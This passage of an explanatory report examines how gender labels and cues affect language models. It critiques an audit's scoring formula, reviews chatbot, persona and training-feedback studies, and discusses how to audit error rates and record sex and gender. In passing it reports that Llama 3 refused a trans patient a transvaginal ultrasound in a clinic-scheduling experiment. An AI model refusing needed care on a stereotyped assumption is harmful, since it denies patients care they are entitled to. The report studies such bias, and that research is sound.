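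### Problems with the summary score

The matched ratios are a sound measure, but the summary score is not, at least as the paper defines it. The formula adds up log probabilities for every pair of an opening and a gender term. The 10 pairs that fit the folk view count as positive and the other 60 as negative:

score = (1/7) × (sum of ln P for the 10 expected pairs − sum of ln P for the 60 others)

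A model that gives each of the seven terms a probability of 1/7 after every opening should score zero, because it favors none of them. Since ln(1/7) is about −1.95, it instead scores (−19.5 + 116.8)/7, or about 13.9, which is more than four times Mixtral's score. The paper would count this as evidence of the folk view, since it says that a score above zero indicates that view.

The published scores must have come from a calculation other than the printed formula. Any model that ranks the expected term first after every opening, as Mixtral did, would score at least 13.9 on that formula, or 6.0 with base-10 logarithms. The paper's appendix gives no other formula. The caption to the chart of scores mentions 60 prompts and six gender terms, but the formula uses 70 pairs and seven terms.

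Averaging the two groups separately before subtracting would give the indifferent model a score of zero, but the score would still be skewed because five of the seven terms are rare. Suppose that a model gives "a man" and "a woman" a probability of 0.01 each after every opening, and the other five terms one in a billion each. This model makes no connection between sex and gender, since testosterone and estrogen lead to identical predictions. Its corrected score would still be about 13.4, only because terms such as "genderfluid" are less common than "a man" and "a woman".

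Larger models might therefore score higher partly because they predict common phrases better. Comparing only "a man" with "a woman" would avoid both problems, since each opening would then have one expected term and one alternative. But it would leave out the terms the audit was designed to include, which would need the matched ratios.

The much larger Llama and Mistral models also learned from newer text, up to 2023, while the GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 models learned from text no later than about 2019. Comparisons within a family are therefore a better test of the effect of size. In all five families the largest model scored higher than the smallest, which would happen by chance only once in 32 times if size made no difference. This result and the matched ratios make it fairly likely that larger models connect sex and gender more strongly, but the correlation of 0.89 is a poor measure of how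 much more strongly.

Rarity also weakens the comparison with unrelated nouns. The nouns have 9 to 13 letters, much like the gender terms, which partly controls for length, but some of them, such as "apartment" and "marketing", are everyday words. A model that gives "genderfluid" a lower probability than "apartment" after "The person who is female is" has made a mistake, since a person can't be an apartment, but the reason may be that "genderfluid" was rare in its training data. Equally rare adjectives for people, such as "ambidextrous", would be a fairer baseline.

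### Is the link between sex and gender a mistake?

Most people with a uterus call themselves women, so a language model should assign the highest probability to "a woman" when continuing a sentence about a person with a uterus. Suppose that 99 of every 100 such people are women. A model that matched this proportion exactly would give "a woman" 99 times the probability of all the alternatives combined, which is a log ratio of ln 99, or about 4.6. The audit counts any positive score as the folk view, so an accurate model would fail it.

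Whether the link is a fault also depends on what the model is for. Liu and colleagues use such predictions to study fiction, so a model corrected to remove the link would not be useful to them.

Hormone prompts are especially hard to interpret. Everyone has some testosterone, so "The person who has testosterone", read literally, describes almost everyone. Many trans men take testosterone and many trans women take estrogen, so "a man" and "a woman" are the right answers for them, but the audit counts both as evidence of the folk view. It also treats "transgender" and "a man" as alternatives, although a trans man is both.

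Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher would not be satisfied with accuracy, because they think language shapes norms as well as reflecting them. They take from Butler the idea that language limits which genders people can imagine. If millions of people read text in which only women have a uterus, they may find it harder to imagine a man who has one. This follows from Butler's claim that repetition sustains norms, but the audit didn't test it, since it didn't have people read the sentences. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues answered the same objection more modestly, saying that computer systems should at least not amplify a bias that already exists in society.

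The 2025 paper suggests one way that amplification could happen. Developers can set a chatbot to choose the most probable word nearly every time. A model that gives "a woman" a probability of 99% would then write it almost 100% of the time, losing nearly all the exceptions. The researchers suggest making the output more varied as a partial remedy.

Their other grounds concern healthcare and include harm to cisgender women. The project page for *Gender Trouble in Language Models* warns that a model with a rigid link between "woman" and "uterus" could give poor advice to a woman who has had a hysterectomy, as well as to a trans woman. Hafner adds that a woman with polycystic ovary syndrome may have raised testosterone. The association with mental illness could lead to diagnostic overshadowing, in which doctors attribute a physical symptom to a patient's mental health and treat the real cause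 late.

Some of that association may be accurate on average, since research has linked repeated misgendering with anxiety and depression. That wouldn't justify attributing a particular trans patient's chest pain to anxiety. But the audit measured the probabilities of sentence endings, and a model with the same associations could still give that patient good advice. The harm depends on whether the model treats a frequent pattern as a rule. A more direct test would state the facts, as the pronoun tests do, such as that a patient is a man with a uterus, and check whether the model recommends cervical screening.

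### Later tests with chatbots

All 16 models in the audit date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers tested them on continuing a sentence, which is not how people use a chatbot. Tang and colleagues made a similar complaint about the models in the original pronoun test, such as GPT-2, which had not been trained to follow instructions or adjusted using human feedback. Newer models scored much higher on that test, so GPT-2's results are a poor guide to how they perform.

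*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3. It examined some of the same associations as the audit but did not repeat it. In one task, the models matched positive and negative words with "cisgender" or "transgender". They mostly gave more of the negative words to "transgender", in both English and Spanish, but showed no bias when the researchers asked about the groups directly.

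In another task, each model acted as a clinic's scheduler and had to give one appointment to either a cisgender or a transgender patient. The researchers used 100 pairs of invented patients and presented each pair in both orders. The OpenAI and Gemini models gave significantly more of the mental health, HIV and other sexual health appointments to the transgender patient. Most of the seven models favoured the cisgender patient for gynaecology and breast care.

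Hirsch and colleagues suggest that the models treat how common a kind of patient is as a sign of how urgently that patient needs care. Most gynaecology patients are cisgender women, but a trans man with the same organs needs the same care. Treating a frequent pattern as a rule can therefore lead to wrong decisions. In one case, Llama 3 refused a trans patient a transvaginal ultrasound on the assumption that gender-affirming care had removed the need for it.

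The design probably exaggerates how strong the preference is. The models had to choose between two people without any clinical information, so even a slight preference could decide nearly every case the same way. When the researchers gave both patients symptoms of equal urgency, the preferences shrank but did not disappear. Asking for an explanation also reduced the preference in gynaecology, but in mental health it led the models to choose the transgender patient even more often.

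Evidence from ordinary chatbot conversations is mixed. Nonbinary people interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) complained that ChatGPT reduced them to their struggles. But *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) found stereotyped assumptions in only 2 of 50 answers to mental health questions from people who said they were LGBTQIA+.

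## How gender labels and cues change what systems produce

If a system uses gender labels to decide what to write, and later systems learn from its writing, a stereotype could grow stronger with each round of training. But models also learn to associate words with women or men from unlabelled text, so stereotypes might grow without labels.

### An example of amplification

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of texts by women and men, and the phrase "so excited" occurs in 30% of the women's texts and 10% of the men's. Someone who guesses "female" whenever the phrase appears will be right 75% of the time, because women wrote 30 of every 40 texts that contain it.

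A developer then trains a style transfer system on these texts, using a classifier that rewards output that sounds like the requested gender. Because the phrase is good evidence for "female", the system learns to put it in every "female" text and no "male" text, even though 70% of the texts women wrote don't contain it.

If the system's output makes up 20% of the next training set, the new rates are

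women: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 100% = 44%

men: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0% = 8%

A text with the phrase now has a 44/52 chance (about 85%) of being labeled "female", even though no human writer has changed. A classifier trained on the new set would give the phrase more weight than the old classifier did.

The rates after that depend on the other 80% of the data. If developers collect fresh human writing each time, the rates stay at 44% and 8% however often they repeat the process. If they reuse the previous training set, the rates reach about 55% and 6% in the second round and eventually approach 100% and 0%.

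In this example, rewarding a system for choosing the most common wording distorts usage more than giving it gender labels does. A system that used the phrase in 30% of its "female" texts and 10% of its "male" ones would not change the rates. A system with no gender labels that always chose the most common wording would never use the phrase, since 80% of all texts lack it. If women and men each used that system for a fifth of their texts, the rates would fall to 24% and 8%, and women would still account for 75% of the texts containing the phrase.

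### Looking for feedback in practice

The example shows a mechanism, and its figure of 20% is plausible. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of the web pages a crawler could reach in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had been growing by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. But developers filter web pages before training on them, and probably very little of this text comes from systems rewarded for sounding like one gender.

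The closest thing to a direct test of feedback is a laboratory experiment. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. They had it generate new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated this for five rounds. In some runs the model completed biographies from their first 30 or so words, and so wrote about half of each text. In others it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human-written examples.

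After each round, the model read human-written biographies it had not trained on and chose between two professions for each, such as nurse and physician. For each of the 28 professions, the researchers compared how often the model chose correctly for women and for men, then combined the differences into one gap, in percentage points.

| Later training text | Starting point each round | Gap at the start | Highest gap afterwards | Final gap |
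|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies again | Previous round's model | 13.2 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Completed biographies | Previous round's model | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Completed biographies | Earlier model | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Whole generated biographies | Previous round's model | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Whole generated biographies | Earlier model | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The gap rose in all four settings with generated text and stayed higher in three of them. In the first setting, the model's recognition rate for nurses was initially 9 points higher for women than for men, and by the end it was 43 points higher.

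In the setting where the gap fell back, the model's accuracy at the task also dropped, from 80% to 72%. The gaps for individual professions varied a lot too. For fashion models, the gap went from 21 points in women's favour to 24 points in men's between the last two rounds of the first setting. A change of two or three points in the combined gap therefore means little, but a rise from 13 to 19 while the human-text run stayed below 13 is harder to dismiss.

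The generator needed no gender label for this, and the researchers used labels only to measure the gap. The model could pick up a person's gender from the opening words or the examples, which often contained "she" or "he". However, it had just half a billion parameters, and generated text made up half or more of its later training data. Proskurina and colleagues cite earlier work in which keeping enough human text in the training data prevented or reduced the general decline that comes from training on generated text.

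Generating text repeatedly doesn't always strengthen a bias. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) had a small Google model produce five new instructions from each of 50 originals, such as one to describe a nurse's responsibilities. They fed the results back in for three rounds without retraining the model. One measure was the share of instructions whose meaning was much closer to typical "male" or "female" ones. This share rose to 11% when it started at 8%, but fell to 20% when it started at 27%.

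Kattamuri and colleagues conclude that the model drifts towards its own level of bias, about 11% to 13%. That is a reasonable guess, but the highest group was still well above that level when the experiment stopped, and the 8% represents only four of 50 instructions. Their other measure, stereotypical pairings of pronouns and jobs, rose from 20% to 34% in the low group and barely changed in the high group.

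In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts. In all three, the complexity of people's writing varied less in the years after ChatGPT's release. When the researchers had language models polish texts written by people, the variation fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the model and the kind of text.

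When language models polish text, they can also blur gender cues. In *Secret Keepers* (2024), rewriting by language models weakened 31% of the classifiers that predicted an author's gender. The system without labels in the example similarly removed a cue when it dropped the phrase. The result isn't necessarily neutral, because Sourati and colleagues also found that rewriting amplifies patterns associated with dominant characteristics and suppresses others.

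Nobody seems to have traced the effect of a gender label in a deployed system through the text the system produces and into a later model. Labels could plausibly reinforce themselves this way, and there is fair laboratory evidence for a version of this feedback without labels, but no one has shown it happening on the web.

### Asking a chatbot to sound feminine

A gender instruction can change what a model writes. Fadaei and colleagues had participants rate how masculine or feminine a chatbot seemed. Each participant had five chats with one model (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5), which produced 5,264 usable chats in total. A hidden instruction told the model how masculine-coded or feminine-coded its tone and wording should be, without giving examples of either style.

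Models given feminine instructions wrote longer replies with interjections such as "aww" and "oooh", and called people "sweetie" or "darling". Replies were shorter and blunter when the instructions were masculine. One participant described a chatbot as a "gym bro" and another compared one to a teenage girl. The researchers read a selection of chats and didn't count these features, so the study can't show how common they were.

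Dinan and colleagues' 2020 model, trained on comments that a classifier had tagged by gender, also produced an "aww." In 2026, general chatbots gave the same sort of reply after only a few lines of instruction. Deleting the tags from old datasets would therefore no longer prevent this kind of caricature.

Participants used the same scale as the instructions, from 0 to 6.

| Instruction | Average rating | Standard deviation |
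|---|---|---|
| 0, very masculine | 1.76 | 1.44 |
| 1, moderately masculine | 1.98 | 1.36 |
| 2, slightly masculine | 2.27 | 1.40 |
| 3, neither | 2.73 | 1.30 |
| 4, slightly feminine | 3.52 | 1.34 |
| 5, moderately feminine | 3.88 | 1.45 |
| 6, very feminine | 4.27 | 1.49 |

The average ratings cover only 2.5 points of a possible 6. Some of this narrowing is unavoidable, because anyone who disagrees with a rating of 0 can only choose a higher one. Some participants also resisted the stereotypes. One treated football as a masculine cue but added that she was a woman and had watched a game the day before.

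The chats meant to be neither masculine nor feminine leaned slightly masculine, averaging 1.5 points below the "very feminine" chats but only 1.0 above the "very masculine" ones. Fadaei and colleagues suggest that people may treat masculinity as the default, so a plain style sounds a little male. Alternatively, the models may exaggerate femininity more readily than masculinity.

The study had no chats without a gender instruction, so it can't show how much the instruction changed the models' usual style. The instruction also asked for *coded* language, which the models produced. A user who requests that style may enjoy it, but some participants found the feminine chats annoying or infantilising. A company that gave every customer labelled "female" such a chatbot would impose the style on people who never asked for it.

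### Speaking for a group

Some researchers and companies give a model a demographic persona, for example by telling it to answer as a woman, so that it can stand in for people in surveys or product tests. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) argues that this will misrepresent people because of how models learn. Web pages rarely state their author's gender, and when a page contains the words "nonbinary person", someone outside the group may well have written it. Training also rewards the most likely wording, so the model reproduces little of the disagreement within a group.

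Researchers told four models from 2023 to speak from the perspective of one of 16 groups living in America, and collected 100 replies to each question. They also recruited 3,200 people. Some answered as members of a group and others imitated a group they didn't belong to.

When asked what it is like to be nonbinary in America, the models gave replies that were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 16 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models). On political questions, the same was true in 32 of 48 comparisons for nonbinary personas and 26 of 48 for women. This rarely happened when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to reword it positively, because the persona made little difference to those answers.

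The models' replies were also less varied than people's on every question and nearly every measure. 100 replies from GPT-4 usually fell into only three of five categories. Replies generated in the voice of nonbinary people tended to include complaints that others ignored their pronouns. The nonbinary participants gave more varied accounts, including one from a transmasculine person who uses both "he" and "they".

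The gender label is probably not the main cause of this flatness. In a separate test of how varied the answers to a prompt could be, Wang and colleagues found that replies were generally least varied when the model had no persona. Giving it a demographic group added some variety, but a star sign or a random list of hobbies added as much or more. The label itself added a stock voice, with GPT-4 opening with "Hey sis" as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" as a white man.

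The way a prompt signals identity also affects the replies. When prompts used a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of "a Black man", the replies were often closer to what members of the group had written, though not for every model and less so for white names. Explicit labels seem to bring in more of what outsiders write. Later researchers have tested different signals. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), for example, signals a woman persona with words such as "woman" or "female", with pronouns, or with the title "Ms."

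The four models are old, and Wang and colleagues make no claim about models trained in other ways, such as on human feedback from the start. But they expect the problems to last as long as developers train on web text with the same objective.

Interviews suggest that removing the gender label helps some people and disappoints others. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, participants compared ChatGPT's answers to prompts about a woman, a man, a nonbinary person and a person of unspecified gender. Nonbinary participants thought the "woman" answers were emotional and reflected an assumption that women had less power, while the "man" answers used bigger words and reinforced traditional roles. Some liked the neutrality of the "person" answers, but others felt it overlooked what is particular about being nonbinary.

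### Plainer replies without a label

A model may also use bigger or smaller words for different people when nobody has mentioned gender. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters from a collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two styles. One had more features that linguists have associated with women, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" and expressive adjectives. The other was more direct, with fewer hedges and "I" in place of "we".

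The researchers then gave both versions to four models. Replies to the style associated with women generally used shorter words and were easier to read. GPT-4's replies to that style were also less formal. Its emails averaged 60.2 on a formality scale, compared with 63.1 for the direct style, and its job applications averaged 66.0, compared with 67.7. The politeness of the replies didn't differ significantly, although the requests in the style associated with women were far more polite.

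In another version of the experiment, the researchers added an instruction to sign off with a woman's or a man's name. The names had no significant effect on the complexity of the replies, but the style still did, so an audit that changed only the names would have missed the effect of style.

These differences are small. In the version with names, the job applications differed by about half a school year in reading level, and the emails by even less. The replies in that version did not differ significantly in length, although Van Koevering and Field call them shorter in their summary. A plainer email also isn't necessarily worse. When GPT-4 judged which writer was more competent in 105 pairs of documents, it chose the writer of the document from the direct request 25 times and the other writer 11 times, but called 67 pairs a tie.

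The hedged requests also exaggerate how people write. Human raters gave them only 3.35 out of 5 for realism, while the direct versions got 4.33, about the same as real requests. Under 1% of real prompts in the collection had a tag question. If 10% of women's requests and 5% of men's were as heavily hedged as the rewritten ones, emails for women and men would differ in formality by about 0.15 points on average, but people who hedge that heavily would get the full difference of nearly 3 points.

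Some of the effect may come from the request itself. A user who writes "Let's compose an email together" invites a conversation, and in the paper's example the model begins by chatting about how to start. This makes the reply less formal overall, even if the email in it is just as formal.

Van Koevering and Field suggest that the models may treat style as a proxy for gender. They found that one model's internal activity encodes both the style of a request and the gender of the name most clearly at the same stage of processing, but that the two signals are largely independent there. This independence fits better with a model that reacts to tentative wording itself than with one that infers gender from it. Ochs's account of *wa* would lead one to expect this. If hedging conveys uncertainty, and more women than men have learned to hedge, a model that responds only to the uncertainty will still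 treat women and men differently on average.

### Stated and assumed genders

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. The model first learns to predict ordinary text, then trains on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and on tasks with results that can be checked automatically. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* follows a small version of OLMo 3, whose developers publish its training data, through all four stages. The researchers had it write 19,200 short narratives about workers in 15 occupations. For half, the prompt stated the worker's gender, and for the other half, the model had to choose one.

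When the prompt stated no gender, the model made the worker a woman more often than women's share of the job in American employment figures, except in the most male-dominated jobs. Training raised the odds of a woman to 2.3 times the base model's after the example answers, 2.8 times after the pairs and 3.1 times after the last stage. If the base model made the worker a woman half the time, the final model would do so about 76% of the time.

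The order of the jobs was still stereotypical, and adding more women did not make the model less likely to associate carpentry with men. The odds that a secretary was a woman were about eight times the odds for an artist, while the odds for a carpenter were less than a hundredth of those for an artist. If half the artists were women, about 89% of secretaries and fewer than 1% of carpenters would be.

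The rise after the first stage may be partly due to the prompts, because the base model continued a first-person description while the later versions followed an instruction. The estimates for the three later stages overlap, so it isn't clear that each stage increased the effect further. The direction also depends on the task. In the study of animal stories, an OLMo 3 model used "he" for 78% of the animals it gave a gender.

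The increase in women has no simple explanation in the training text. In the example answers, words for women outnumbered words for men by only 7.7%, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. If the model had just copied how often women and men appeared in those jobs, it should have chosen more men after training.

When the gender was stated, the base model's stories about women varied slightly more in content than its stories about men. Later training increased the variety of stories about men by 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations, but of stories about women by less than 0.3, so stories about men became more varied than those about women. When the model chose the gender, later training had similar effects on stories about women and men.

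This is some of the best evidence that a label itself has an effect, because the same model wrote about the same jobs in both cases. It is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that personas flatten groups, in a model from a later generation. But gender affected how favourably the stories portrayed people much less than occupation did. The base model's gap between women and men was 0.2 standard deviations, while the gap between teachers and mechanics was more than 2.

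### How much depends on the label

These studies measure different things, so nobody can say what percentage of the harm each cause accounts for. On this evidence, most stereotyping would survive if developers deleted every gender label, because models learn the conventions from ordinary text and respond to the cues in it. The small model trained on its own biographies would still become worse at recognising men who are nurses, a hedged request would still get a plainer reply, and OLMo 3 would still make nearly every carpenter a man.

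Deleting labels would help most where a system is instructed to write as a woman or a man, or is rewarded for sounding like one. In these cases the label turns a tendency into a rule, as in the example where 30% became 100%. Labels also change who is affected. A system that responds to a hedged style affects anyone who hedges, whatever their gender, but a system that acts on the label "female" treats every woman the same way, along with anyone the name list has mislabelled as female.

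Training text is the most basic source of the problem, but changing the proportions of women and men in it may not be enough. OLMo 3's example answers had slightly more words for women than for men, but the model kept its stereotypes about jobs. The later training its developers chose changed how often women appeared, and the rewards or instructions a developer chooses can exaggerate whatever a model has learned.

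Labels can also weaken a stereotype. In one condition, Kattamuri and colleagues paired each gendered instruction with its opposite, so that "male nurse" and "female engineer" appeared alongside the usual versions. This pairing requires knowing which gender each instruction mentions. They then trained a classifier to predict gender associations from the instructions, and measured how strongly it leaned towards one gender. The average lean fell from 0.207 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, while filtering out the most stereotyped instructions reduced it only to 0.192. The experiment was small, and balanced instructions don't guarantee a fair chatbot.

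## Can unequal treatment be measured without fixed categories?

A company that deletes every gender label can't find out whether its software makes more mistakes about women than about men. This is the strongest practical objection to dropping labels. It also matters to critics of gender categories, many of whom want to show that language systems treat women and nonbinary people unfairly.

Before Larson's guidelines were published, a reviewer warned that telling researchers to avoid using gender unless they need it might discourage them from checking their systems for bias. Larson replied that such checks require gender, and that anyone planning one should follow the other guidelines from the start. Auditors may therefore record gender, but Larson's reply leaves open which kind of label they should use.

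### Comparing error rates

The usual check is a disaggregated audit, which calculates a system's error rate separately for each group instead of for everyone at once. Suppose that a hiring tool screens 1,000 women and 1,000 men whom experts have judged to be qualified, so that every rejection is an error. The audit reports

gap = error rate in group A − error rate in group B

If the tool rejects 200 of the women and 100 of the men, the error rates are 20% and 10%, and the gap is 10 percentage points. The overall error rate of 15% does not show this gap.

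Random labelling mistakes shrink this gap, just as they shrink other differences between women and men. If someone guessed the applicants' genders and got 15% of each group wrong, the audit would report

"female": 0.85 × 20% + 0.15 × 10% = 18.5%

"male": 0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 20% = 11.5%

When the labels are 85% accurate, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 7. An auditor who knows the accuracy can recover the true gap by dividing 7 by 0.7 (0.85 minus 0.15). An auditor who doesn't will report that the tool is fairer than it is, so a company that wants to hide unequal treatment would benefit from inaccurate labels.

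This correction works only if the labelling mistakes are random. If they aren't, bad labels can exaggerate unfairness as well as hide it. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 30% of applicants who hedge in their writing and 10% of those who don't. If 30% of women and 20% of men hedge, the tool wrongly rejects 16% of women and 14% of men, a gap of 2 points. An auditor who guesses gender from writing style, and labels everyone who hedges "female" and everyone else "male", will report a gap of 20 points.

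### Groups too small to measure

Accurate labels don't help much if a group has very few members. In the 2026 chatbot experiment by Fadaei and colleagues, 585 of the 1,060 participants described themselves as female and 450 as male. Fifteen were nonbinary, three genderfluid and one agender, and six preferred not to say. When a system makes an error for a share p of n people, the usual margin of error is about

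1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the 19 people who named another gender, an error rate of 50% would have a margin of about 22 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. For the 585 women, the margin would be 4 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points for the smallest group would take about 384 people from that group, which at the same recruitment rate would require more than 21,000 participants in total. Even then, the result would be an average over three different genders.

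The experiment also shows how records can hide a small group. Fadaei and colleagues compared people's answers with the records of Prolific, the platform that recruited them. The two sources matched for 97% of the 1,047 people who had both. But 24 of the 25 people who had chosen neither "female" nor "male" were listed as one or the other, because Prolific had recorded their sex. An auditor who relied on those records would have had good data on women and men, but could not have known that these 24 people had chosen neither label.

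Mistaken answers can inflate the count of a small group. The Government Statistical Service's *Developing sex and gender identity harmonised standards* (2026), a progress report from British official statisticians, warns that people who tick the intersex box by mistake may outnumber those who are intersex. On a narrow definition, about 18 in every 100,000 people are intersex. If one in 200 of the others ticks the box by accident, about 500 people will be counted alongside those 18, and any error rate calculated for the group will mostly reflect people who are not intersex.

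### The case for recording sex

Some researchers would record sex, which doesn't change with the setting or the question. The fullest official statement of this view is *Review of data, statistics and research on sex and gender* (Sullivan, 2025), a British government review led by the sociologist Alice Sullivan, whose team examined more than 800 datasets, surveys and policies. It recommends that public bodies ask "What is your sex?" by default, with the answers "female" and "male" and a note that the question means sex at birth. It says organisations that also want to know who is transgender or nonbinary should ask separately. Sullivan would leave the word "gender" out of questions because it can mean sex, social roles or identity.

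The review's full report, published by the Social Research Institute at University College London, treats gender as social, defining it as the stereotypes and roles that a society attaches to each sex. Under this definition individuals don't have a gender, but researchers need to know their sex to see how the roles affect them. The report's best example is the number of boys born for every 100 girls, which has risen well above the usual level in countries where many parents prefer sons and abort female fetuses. In these cases sex affects the chance of being born, before a child can perform a gender or identify with one.

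Sullivan's statistical argument is about questions that offer "female", "male" and "nonbinary" in one list. Most people answer with their sex and a few with their gender identity. A trans woman who ticks "female" is counted in a much larger group, so researchers can't tell whether employers treat her like other women, like men or worse than either. They could investigate this if the data had one column for sex and another for being trans. The guidance on Britain's compulsory pay gap reports has a similar fault, because it lets employers leave out staff who identify as neither women nor men, and the reports then can't be used to detect unequal pay for those staff.

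The questions surveys ask about sex and gender have changed a lot. All 58 pre-1970 surveys that Sullivan's team examined asked about sex. Of the 70 from 2020 onwards, 23 asked about sex, 11 of them calling it "gender", and the other 47 asked about gender identity. The Government Statistical Service's later review seems to conflict with this. Among the questions about sex it found in active surveys, 71 offered only "female" and "male", and only 13 offered more than two categories. The samples differ, but the findings are also compatible, because the guidance beside the same two boxes can change what they mean.

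How much this matters depends on the size of the groups. If one person in 200 gives different answers about sex and gender identity, a gap of 10 points between all women and all men would change by about a tenth of a point. The choice matters far more for rare events. Suppose men commit 980 of 1,000 offences of some kind and women 20. If the police record 10 of the men as female, the count for women rises by half. Sullivan's concern about crime statistics is therefore much stronger than the same concern about a national pay gap or a hiring tool with thousands of applicants.

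### Replies to Sullivan

Jay Todd and Felicity Callard published a response to the Sullivan Review in 2026. It was the first peer-reviewed response, according to the University of Glasgow's *UK research and trans inclusion threatened by Sullivan Review recommendations* (2026). They argue that compulsory recording of birth sex overrides participants' autonomy and researchers' academic freedom, that the review ignores the complexity of sex development, and that some intersex people cannot answer accurately using its two categories.

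This reply is partly unfair. The university's summary describes Sullivan as recommending a single binary model for all data on sex and gender, but she also proposes a question on trans identity that includes "non-binary" as an answer. She would let people skip the sex question for some purposes, but not where a missing answer could be dangerous, as in medicine.

Todd and Callard make a stronger case against recording sex by observation. Sullivan says that interviewers and police officers may lawfully record someone's sex by looking at them, provided they note that they did so. Todd and Callard object that this could misclassify both trans and cisgender people. This method also doesn't produce the data Sullivan wants, because an interviewer who writes "female" after a glance has recorded how a person looks to others, which West and Zimmerman call a sex category. With the note Sullivan requires,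 later users of the data would at least know that it was recorded by observation.

Privacy is a harder problem for the two-question design. A table with one column for sex at birth and another for gender identity identifies every trans person in it, and in a firm with 60 employees that may be one person whom everybody can name. Sullivan accepts that the information is sensitive and the group small, and tells organisations to collect only what they intend to use. TransActual's *Statement on the Sullivan Review* quotes a description of similar policies as "an unjustifiable invasion of people's privacy". In the same statement, Kevin Guyan, who researches gender data at the University of Edinburgh, calls the review a hangover from the previous government's campaign against "wokeism in science". That campaign may explain why ministers commissioned the review, but it doesn't affect whether a mixed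 question hides how trans women are treated.

The medical argument only partly supports Sullivan. Her report cites cases in which the National Health Service failed to invite trans patients for screening because their records no longer showed their sex. A trans man with a cervix who is listed as male may never get a reminder, which could be fatal. Recording sex at birth would put him back on the screening list, but it would also add women who have had their cervix removed. A record of each patient's organs would therefore work better than a record of either sex or gender.

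British policy remains unsettled. In March 2026 a Home Office minister said that departments were still considering Sullivan's findings (Parallel Parliament, *Data, Statistics and Research on Sex and Gender Independent Review*, 2026). In May the Government Statistical Service said it expected to publish a new standard for data on sex that summer, while its work on gender identity was at an earlier stage.

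### When an audit needs official statistics

Audits of language models use official categories because auditors often need something to compare a model with. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* used only two genders to match American employment figures. The researchers had another language model infer each invented worker's gender from the story. They tested that model on 9,600 stories for which they had specified the gender. It inferred the specified gender in 90.5% of them, no gender in 4% and the other gender in 5.5%. The researchers couldn't rely on counting pronouns because about one story in six was in the first person and had no gendered pronouns.

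If those mistakes were random, they would shrink a difference between women and men by about 11%, which is tolerable in a study that found very large differences between jobs. The missing third category is a more serious limit, and a better classifier would not remove it.

An audit of error rates doesn't have this limit. The company with the hiring tool compares groups of its own applicants, so it doesn't need census data on how many nonbinary people there are. Official statistics limit only audits that check whether a group appears as often as it should. Even for those audits, the employment figures show who has which job today, and the researchers who used them say that models need not match them.

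### Choosing a label by its purpose

Gautam (2025), in *Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP*, teaches students to separate defining an abstract concept from the later step of devising a way to measure it. For gender, this suggests settling what the study is about before choosing the label.

| Question | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How do others treat someone? | Perceived gender, and who perceived it | Whether shoppers trust a review less under a woman's name |
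| How should a system address someone? | Self-declared gender or pronouns | A chatbot that writes a reference |
| What care does a patient need? | The relevant sex characteristics | Cervical screening |
| What does a text indicate about its speaker? | The evidence in the text | Matching a sentence to a fictional character |

*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), in the last row, describes a dataset from Duolingo, a language-learning company whose app has cartoon characters who speak the practice sentences. A male character shouldn't say "I am a mother", so the company needs to know which sentences suggest a particular kind of speaker. Annotators gave a sentence a gender label only if its words supported one. "We are boys" counts as male, but "My wife is smart" counts only as adult, because a woman could also say it.

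Annotators checked 3,000 sentences for gender and labeled 188 "male" and 124 "female", leaving about 90% with neither label. French speakers who call themselves "végétarienne" reveal a gender through the word's ending, while English speakers who say "I'm a vegetarian" do not. The same person could therefore get a label in one language and none in the other, which is correct if the label describes the sentence rather than the person.

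Writing the rule down changed many of the labels. Gao and colleagues compared the new labels with the company's old ones using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For gender, kappa was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.05 in English. Earlier annotators had disagreed about, for example, whether to guess a speaker's gender from a partner's. The figures overstate the problem because the researchers chose sentences on which a model had disagreed with the old labels.

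Clear rules also helped the models that Gao and colleagues tested. GPT-4.1's F1 for "female" was 88.9 out of 100 with the detailed rules in its instructions, and 71.1 with a one-line definition. But the sentences are short and fictional, and the only genders they provided evidence for were male and female. Gao and colleagues warn against using such a model to infer anything about real people without checks in each language and human review of unclear cases. The approach would also leave most real texts unlabelled, including Andrea's drill review, with its "solid" and "love it".

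### Auditing a hiring tool

Suppose Andrea, who is nonbinary, applies for a job, and the company's hiring tool marks down applicants with women's names. An audit by self-declared gender would count Andrea's rejection in a tiny nonbinary group and would not reveal the cause. The harm depends on whether the tool treats "Andrea" as a woman's name, so an auditor has to test that.

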